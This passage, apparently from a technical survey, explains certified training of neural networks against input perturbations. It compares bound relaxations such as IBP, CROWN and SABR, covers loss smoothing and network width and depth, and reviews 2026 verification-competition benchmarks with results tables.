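Batch normalisation is also easy to get wrong, and *CTBENCH* reports two faults in published code. When a program splits a batch into parts to save memory, it may normalise with the statistics of each part instead of those of the whole batch. It may also use different statistics for the attack and the ordinary loss in the same training step, so that the two losses are in effect computed on different networks.

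Lyu and colleagues instead replaced ReLU with a ramp function with learnable parameters. They report more variety in neuron states and higher certified accuracy than earlier methods.

More recent results complicate the idea that dead neurons cause the loss of accuracy. *CTBENCH* measures the share of neurons active on unperturbed images of digits, which is 43% after ordinary training. At ε = 0.1, two newer methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, leave fewer neurons active than IBP but have higher test and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, they leave more neurons active than IBP and again have higher accuracy on both measures. A network can evidently do without many of its neurons on an easy task. On CIFAR-10 at large ε, none of the certified training methods keeps more neurons active.

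### Training on smaller boxes

SABR reduces the pressure towards tight bounds by training on smaller boxes. An attack finds an input x′ with a high loss, and SABR then runs IBP on a box of radius λε around x′, where λ is a fixed fraction. The method is ordinary IBP training at λ = 1 and adversarial training at λ = 0. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also shrinks the interval after every ReLU towards zero. This loss is unsound because the small box leaves out most of the region, but the proofs are unaffected because they come from a separate verifier after training.

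Mao and colleagues varied λ on CNN7 at 2/255 and certified the networks with MN-BAB, a complete verifier. As they reduced λ from 1, τ fell sharply and test accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose until λ reached about 0.4, where τ dropped below 0.5. High tightness had therefore reduced both kinds of accuracy without helping MN-BAB certify more inputs.

They then varied ε and λ together on a smaller network. Tightness depended mostly on λε, the radius of the box that SABR propagates. For example, training with ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.1 should give about the same τ as ε = 0.005 and λ = 0.4, although the first network has to be robust on a region four times as wide. The same pattern held on digits, except for ε above 0.2.

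Other methods reach a similar compromise in different ways:

- TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel.
- STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.
- MTL-IBP computes an adversarial loss and an IBP loss separately and takes a weighted average.

Across these methods, *CTBENCH* finds that at small ε the networks with the lowest τ always have the highest certified accuracy, and that the best ones have a τ close to 0. At larger ε this relation no longer holds. Networks with similar τ can differ widely in certified accuracy, and all of them have much tighter bounds than those trained at small ε.

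A complete verifier can handle a low τ because its linear bounds keep the cancellation between paths, and certified training leaves few unstable neurons to loosen those bounds. *CTBENCH* estimated the number of unstable neurons on digits by applying 50 random perturbations to each image and counting the neurons that switched. This method can miss unstable neurons, but it can't have missed many in the certified networks because its count was very close to the IBP count. At ε = 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many switching neurons as EDAC, an advanced form of adversarial training.

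Some training on bounds still seems necessary for networks of this size. *CTBENCH* ran MN-BAB on adversarially trained versions of CNN7 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and MN-BAB certified none of the first ten images in any setting.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Although IBP is loose, Jovanović and colleagues found that it gave a better training loss than tighter relaxations. They trained the same digit classifier with five relaxations at ε = 0.3, using each for both training and certification. Tightness in the table is the area under the certification curve on an ordinarily trained network.

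| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training | Loss has jumps | Loss is highly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | No | No |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | Yes | No |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Parallel lines | 3.00 | 69.8% | No | Yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Yes | Yes |

Part of the puzzle comes from measuring tightness on an ordinary network. On IBP-trained networks, CROWN's default lines can give far looser bounds than IBP, so the ranking can change during training. This doesn't explain why hBox trains worse than IBP. hBox treats stable neurons exactly and uses IBP's interval for unstable ones, so it is at least as tight as IBP on every network and can certify any weights that IBP can. Jovanović and colleagues point out that hBox could therefore never do worse than IBP with a perfect optimiser. Its worse results must come from how training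 searches for the weights.

They blame two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity, where a tiny change in a weight makes the bound jump. Consider the lower bound that CROWN computes for

max(0, x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1.

For w between −1 and 0, CROWN uses the lower line 0 and the bound is 1. When w exceeds 0, CROWN switches to the line z = x + w and the bound becomes w, so it drops from 1 to nearly 0 as w crosses 0. Training steps that try to lower the bound from w = 0.5 reduce w. Once w falls below 0, the bound jumps to 1 and its slope is zero, so later steps have no gradient to move w back above 0.

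For hBox, the jump occurs when neurons become stable. Suppose two neurons both compute max(0, x + w), and one is subtracted from the other. While they are unstable, hBox treats them as independent, and its lower bound approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both become always active, so hBox recovers their shared dependence on x, the copies of x cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. IBP has no such jump because it treats the neurons as independent even when they are stable.

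The other property is sensitivity. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ and express the output bounds as functions of δ. With IBP, these functions are piecewise linear. With parallel lines, every slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of quantities that depend on δ, and later layers multiply and add such ratios, so the bounds become ratios of polynomials. In the worst case, their degree reaches 2 · 3 · M² in a network with two ReLU layers of M neurons, which is 60,000 for M = 100. Functions of high degree can have many local optima in which training gets stuck.

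The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. IBP is the only relaxation in the table with neither fault, and training with it usually produces the best network across four datasets. But the faults don't explain how the other relaxations rank. CROWN has both faults and parallel lines have only one, yet their results are almost equal. On one fully connected network for images of clothing, CROWN-IBP beat IBP, with 41.1% against 40.4%.

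Jovanović and colleagues also deliberately loosened IBP by widening the interval before every ReLU by an amount that varies between 0 and 1 in a sawtooth pattern. They then changed the number of teeth per unit, which changes the number of jumps but keeps the average widening about the same. Certified accuracy on digits was 81.8% with 1 tooth, 79.9% with 100, and 57.0% with 1,000. The jumps are a plausible cause, but the sawtooth also gets steeper as the teeth get narrower. At 1,000 teeth the slope between jumps is 1,001, so exploding gradients could explain the drop as well.

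Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but none of their modifications beat IBP. Always using z as CROWN's lower line at unstable neurons removes the switch between lines but creates a new jump where a neuron becomes inactive. Using z for inactive neurons too makes the loss continuous but the bounds much looser. Both versions trained worse networks than CROWN's default lines did.

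### Smoothing the loss

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), Balauca, Müller and colleagues smooth the loss without changing the relaxation. They replace the loss at the current weights with its average over many slightly different weights, obtained by adding normally distributed noise. Averaging turns jumps in the loss into slopes and makes local minima shallower. They prove that the smoothed loss is differentiable everywhere, provided the original loss doesn't grow too fast.

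On a small network with CROWN bounds, noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 was too small to remove a bad local minimum. Raising it to 0.00005 removed the minimum, but 0.0005 flattened the loss so much that little was left to optimise.

Computing the exact average takes too much computation, so Balauca and colleagues approximate it. Their method, PGPE, compares the loss at 256 randomly perturbed sets of weights in each step and needs no derivatives. They tested it on a small three-layer network and certified every result with MN-BAB. The table gives certified accuracy.

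| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary gradient | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, ordinary gradient | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, CROWN beats IBP in every row, which supports the view that the shape of the loss limits training with tight relaxations. But smoothing also makes IBP worse in every row, which accounts for part of the reversal. At the larger values of ε, ordinary IBP training is still best. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large regions need the stronger restrictions IBP puts on the weights.

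RGS averages the gradients at two perturbed sets of weights and runs up to 40 times faster than PGPE. On a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters at 2/255, CROWN with RGS reached a certified accuracy of 59.34% and a test accuracy of 72.64%, compared with 56.36% and 70.60% for MTL-IBP. The reason for the gain is less clear than with PGPE. The gradient on either side of a jump in the loss doesn't reflect the jump, so averaging gradients doesn't generally give the gradient of the smoothed loss, as Balauca and colleagues acknowledge. CROWN also required too much computation for them to train CNN7, which has about 17 million parameters.

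### Architectures that keep bounds from growing

A network can also use layers that are unable to widen the intervals. Shi and colleagues mention one such design from 2021, in which ℓ∞-distance neurons replace the usual weighted sums. Such a neuron computes the largest difference between its inputs and its weights, plus a bias:

max(|x₁ − w₁|, …, |xₙ − wₙ|) + b.

If no input changes by more than r, none of these differences changes by more than r, and neither does the largest one. The IBP radius therefore never exceeds ε, however many layers or neurons the network has. The classification can't change if the correct class's logit exceeds every other by more than 2ε, so a proof needs only one run of the network.

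This limits the width of the bounds but doesn't make them exact. Suppose a network's first layer computes |x| and |x − 1|, and its output is the larger of the two. When x ranges from 0 to 1, the output ranges from 0.5 to 1, but IBP computes a range of 0 to 1, so τ is 0.5. IBP still ignores the dependence between the two first-layer values, but this can no longer multiply the radius.

These neurons are hard to train. Jovanović and colleagues note the optimisation difficulties, and Shi and colleagues note the long training schedules. One reason may be that, in the formula, only the input with the largest difference affects the output, so each image gives a gradient to only one of a neuron's n weights.

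An ℓ∞-distance neuron is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its outputs for two inputs are never further apart than the inputs, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. Other networks use weight matrices that never increase straight-line distance. In the eight-layer rotation network, for example, a bound on straight-line distance doesn't grow at all, while the IBP box does.

Such layers suit ℓ2 regions. On the usual box region, a proof based on straight-line distance has to cover every change up to the distance from the center to a corner, which is 55ε for a CIFAR-10 image, so the proof can fail even if the network is robust to every change within the box.

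### Certified accuracy on common benchmarks

Published results for certified training are hard to compare because research groups use different verifiers, time limits and training schedules. *CTBENCH* (ICML 2025) retrained and individually tuned eight methods on CNN7. The table shows IBP and the method with the highest certified accuracy in each setting. TinyImageNet is a harder dataset of small photographs.

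| Dataset and ε | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Certified accuracy, IBP | Best method | Its test accuracy | Its accuracy under attack | Its certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 99.50% | 98.26% | TAPS | 99.16% | 98.58% | 98.52% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 99.50% | 93.80% | TAPS | 98.56% | 94.66% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 55.99% | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
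| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 35.28% | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 19.82% | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

These figures compare training methods on one ReLU architecture, so they don't show what other designs can achieve. The newer losses help most at small ε. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 8.4 points higher than IBP's. At 8/255 the difference is 0.13 points, although its test accuracy is still 5.8 points higher. Careful tuning of IBP removed much of the advantage that earlier papers had reported for newer methods. Going by published results on digits at ε = 0.3, IBP left 8.15% more images uncertified than the best newer method, but the difference was 2.48% when the methods were retrained for comparison.

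Loose bounds at verification time now account for little of the missing accuracy. Images that survive the attack but have no certificate may or may not be robust. On CIFAR-10 they make up 3.3% of the test set at 2/255 and 0.6% at 8/255, so a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most those amounts. Training accounts for more of the loss. Adversarially trained versions of the same network reach up to 72.42% accuracy under attack at 2/255 and 42.48% at 8/255, compared with 67.69% and 36.02% for MTL-IBP. The attacks differ slightly, but *CTBENCH* judges them to be of similar strength.

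The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Of 10,000 digits, six certified training methods all failed to certify 93 at ε = 0.1 and 452 at ε = 0.3. If the methods failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would round to zero in both cases. Some images therefore seem hard for this family of methods, whichever bounds they use in training.

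## Whether extra width or extra depth hurts verification in trained networks

In a random network, τ falls like 1/√d as the width d of a hidden layer grows, so wider networks start training with looser IBP bounds. But when Mao and colleagues trained networks with IBP, the wider ones usually had higher certified accuracy. Both results can hold because training changes the weights, and certified accuracy depends on both how well a network fits the data and how tight its bounds are.

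### What a narrow layer costs

Mao and colleagues support the case for width with a theorem about bottlenecks. Images have thousands of pixel values but vary in far fewer independent ways. If inputs with d coordinates all lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace, a linear network with only k hidden neurons can reproduce every input exactly. Its first layer measures how far the input extends along each of k perpendicular directions, and its second layer rebuilds the input from those k numbers.

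A perturbation region extends outside the subspace because each coordinate varies independently. The network can therefore enlarge the box around an input even though it reproduces the input itself. Mao and colleagues calculate how much the box grows when the k directions are random.

For large d, the entries of a random direction have an average absolute value of about √(2/(πd)). A hidden neuron adds up d inputs with weights of this size, so its interval has a radius of about √(2d/π) · ε. The second layer multiplies this by another such entry, which leaves 2ε/π. IBP adds the contributions of all k neurons without letting any of them cancel:

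IBP radius ≈ 2kε/π.

In the true output, the contributions have random signs and largely cancel, so the radius of the smallest possible box grows only with the square root of k:

best radius ≈ √(2k/π) · ε.

| Hidden neurons k | IBP radius | Best possible radius | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64ε | 0.64ε | 1 |
| 10 | 6.4ε | 2.5ε | 0.39 |
| 100 | 64ε | 8.0ε | 0.125 |
| d, copying each input | ε | ε | 1 |

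For k below d, these values of τ match those of a random network with one hidden layer of width k. With d hidden neurons, the network can instead copy each coordinate separately, which makes IBP exact, but training has to find those weights. A network that uses d random perpendicular directions also reproduces every input, but IBP gives a radius of about 1,960ε for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

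The theorem is only indirect evidence about classifiers, because a classifier doesn't need to reconstruct its input and can discard most of it. The theorem also sets the layer's width equal to the dimension of the data, so it doesn't show what happens when a layer gets wider while the data stay the same. It gives a reason why a narrow layer can be harmful, but experiments are needed to show whether widening helps.

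### Varying depth and width under IBP training

Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. To see how well each network had fitted the training objective, they measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. This share peaked at 7 layers and then dropped. Tightness fell quickly up to 7 layers and rose again in deeper networks.

The deepest networks had tighter final bounds than the 7-layer network, so loose final bounds don't explain their worse performance. Mao and colleagues attribute the drop to regularisation. A deeper network starts with much looser bounds, so training must restrict its weights more, and the network then fits the data less well.

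The drop can't come from a lack of capacity if the extra layers are wide enough to copy their inputs. ReLU outputs are never negative, so another layer can copy them and apply ReLU again without changing the values or their IBP intervals. A 13-layer network could therefore match a 7-layer one, but training didn't find such weights. Stronger regularisation is one possible reason. Depth can also make optimisation harder in other ways, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

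Mao and colleagues varied the width of CNN7, the standard seven-layer network, from 0.5 to 16 times the usual. As width increased, the certified share of training images kept rising, though by smaller amounts, while τ gradually fell.

The theory for random ReLU networks roughly explains why extra depth hurts verification more than extra width. Widening all six hidden layers of CNN7 by a factor of 16 multiplies the initial τ by (1/4)⁶, or about 1/4,000. Adding six layers whose neurons have 576 inputs each multiplies it by 0.074⁶, or about 1/6,000,000. Training therefore has to overcome a much larger initial loss of tightness in the deeper network.

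Certified accuracy can rise while τ falls, as Mao and colleagues found in a smaller experiment. They used IBP to train fully connected digit classifiers with six hidden layers at ε = 0.1.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85.70% | 67.71% | 0.871 |
| 200 | 88.42% | 73.77% | 0.857 |
| 400 | 90.31% | 79.89% | 0.803 |

Certified accuracy rises by 12.2 points, more than twice the gain in test accuracy. The bounds become slightly looser in relative terms, but the wider network has enough margin to make up for it. The narrowest network was evidently too small for the task, so widening a network that is already wide may not produce such a large gain.

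### Small gains on test images

The gains are much smaller for CNN7. Mao and colleagues doubled its width for CIFAR-10 and certified the trained networks with MN-BAB, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. IBP-R, which uses IBP bounds only as a weak regulariser, gained the most.

| ε | Training method | Test accuracy, standard → double width | Certified accuracy, standard → double width |
|---|---|---|---|
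| 2/255 | IBP | 67.93% → 68.06% | 55.85% → 56.18% |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43% → 80.46% | 60.87% → 62.03% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% → 79.89% | 62.84% → 63.28% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 47.35% → 47.83% | 34.17% → 33.98% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 50.78% → 51.56% | 34.12% → 34.95% |

On digits, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy by 0.09 to 0.47 points. On TinyImageNet, doubling the width added 0.46 points for IBP and 0.15 for SABR. Mao and colleagues write that extra width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but their figures include one exception, a drop of 0.19 points for IBP at 8/255.

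They argue that the gains are comparable to several years of progress in certified training. But tuning can matter as much. *CTBENCH* reached 35.28% at 8/255 with well-tuned IBP on a CNN7 of standard width, 1.3 points more than the double-width network here. Extra width still probably helps modestly, since results improved in ten of eleven settings, although a single difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points could be chance.

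### Wide networks that take longer to verify

The results for width are less favourable in more recent networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes standard and wide versions of CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP, which combines an adversarial loss with an IBP loss. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified images, which gives the highest certified accuracy that unlimited time could produce.

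| Dataset and ε | Network | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
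| | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The wide network's certified accuracy at 2/255 is 5.8 points lower, and it has more than twice as many timeouts. If most of the unresolved images are robust, the wide network could still be the more robust of the two. The ranges for the other two pairs also overlap.

The timeouts increase with width at the two smaller values of ε but not at 8/255. This fits the earlier finding that training at small ε leaves IBP bounds loose, so verification relies on a complete verifier, while training at large ε makes the bounds tight. A wider network then gives the verifier more neurons to handle in the cases where it has to search. But it isn't clear from the benchmark's description whether the two versions used the same balance between the adversarial and IBP losses. A smaller weight on the IBP loss could also raise test accuracy and cause more timeouts.

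Each case also takes more computation in a larger network. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), α,β-CROWN could process at most 1,024 cases at once on the researchers' hardware for the standard and narrow CNN7 and the smaller CNN5, but 512 for the wide CNN7 and the larger CNN9 on CIFAR-10. A verifier may therefore time out more often on a wide network even if the bounds are equally tight.

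Network size also limits which bounds a verifier has time to compute. Zhou and colleagues compared their GPU method for tightening hidden bounds with a commercial linear-programming solver. Even when limited to ten iterations, the solver took over 880 times as long per round for similar accuracy. Bounds in a large network can therefore be loose because of limited computing time as well as the limits of the relaxation.

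### Studies of robustness without bounds

Other researchers have studied how width and depth affect the network's own behaviour. According to Mao and colleagues, Wu, Chen and colleagues found in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) that extra width improved ordinary accuracy but made networks less stable under perturbation. In *Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022), Zhu, Liu and colleagues concluded that width improves an approximate measure of average-case robustness but depth doesn't.

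Neither result measures how tight the bounds are. The eight-layer rotation network, for example, has outputs as stable as its inputs, but its IBP box is very loose. Average-case robustness also differs from what a verifier proves, because a single misclassified input in the region makes a proof impossible. Extra width could therefore make a network less stable under ordinary training and still raise certified accuracy under IBP training.

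### The size of networks in the verification competition

The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks in its regular track, up from the 16 that Kaulen and colleagues report for 2025, while its extended track shrank from 9 to 6. The networks range from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Architecture | Input values | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | One hidden layer of 128 neurons | 30 | 1,080 |
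| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 300 neurons in 6 layers | 5 | 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 2 or 3 transformer layers | 3,072 | 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 17 or 19 convolutional and 2 linear layers | 3,072 | 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | Fully connected, many zero weights | 2 | 32 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | Convolutional, 16 layers with weights | 150,528 | 18 |

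α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, so this success rate of 94% mostly doesn't concern large networks.

The totals show that α,β-CROWN can handle some fairly deep residual networks. It left 209 instances unsettled. The CIFAR-100 benchmark and a similar one for TinyImageNet contain 400 instances between them, so it must have settled at least 191 of those, with either a proof or a counterexample. The totals don't show whether it settled any of the 18 instances on VGG-16, so including this 138-million-parameter network in the benchmarks doesn't by itself show that anyone can verify it.

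Case-splitting appears to matter a lot for these results. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack and then tries linear bounds without splitting any neurons. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below α,β-CROWN's number, but only 544 proofs. It also ran without a GPU, which accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

A small network can still be hard for some verifiers. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) tested the verifier Marabou on fully connected digit classifiers. Marabou solved 49% more problems on the same networks when a few selected neurons were relaxed jointly.

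### Separating size from the region and the training

Parameter count is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region into small boxes instead of splitting neurons. On VGG-16, some properties let every pixel change, while others let only one change, so the inputs vary in at most three dimensions.

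Comparing the networks by depth doesn't settle the question either, because they also differ in training and architecture. The residual networks have about 20 layers with weights, and the transformers have only 2 or 3 transformer layers. The proposers trained the residual networks using CROWN bounds, which makes them easier to verify. They trained the transformers mainly on adversarial examples, with a weak IBP loss for one of the two. Transformers also multiply computed values together in their attention layers, so a verifier has to relax products and other nonlinear functions as well as ReLUs. The proposers kept these models shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

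The choice of instances also makes comparisons harder. For CIFAR-100, the proposers left out images that plain CROWN could certify and kept only the two medium-sized networks from an earlier set of four. For the transformers, they removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily certify or that an attack broke, and fixed ε at 1/255. The success rate on the remaining images isn't the network's certified accuracy, and it can't show how difficulty grows with size.

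The benchmark built from the standard and wide CNN7 selects images in a way that hides how much the networks differ in their timeout rates. Its proposer chose ten images per network: two that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. Each network therefore contributes three timeouts, although the share of all test images that timed out varies from 1.3% to 14.3% across networks.

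Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that stable neurons become unstable while all outputs stay the same. A verifier may then fail to prove a property that it could prove before, even though the network is exactly as robust.

Training can have a comparable effect when the architecture stays the same. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) studied a decoder that reconstructs images sent by radio. The decoder was trained with a penalty on an upper bound for its Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a change in the input can grow on its way to the output. In the large decoder, this bound fell from 215.6 to 25.5, and the certified limit on the average pixel error fell from above 1 to 0.08. The penalty probably shrinks the true error range as well, so the bounds are narrower but τ may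 not be higher.

Le and colleagues also tightened the bounds by describing the input region more accurately. An error in estimating the radio channel rotates all received symbols by the same unknown angle, but ordinary intervals let each symbol vary separately. Describing the rotation with two shared numbers lowered the median certified error of the large decoder from 0.46 to 0.27.
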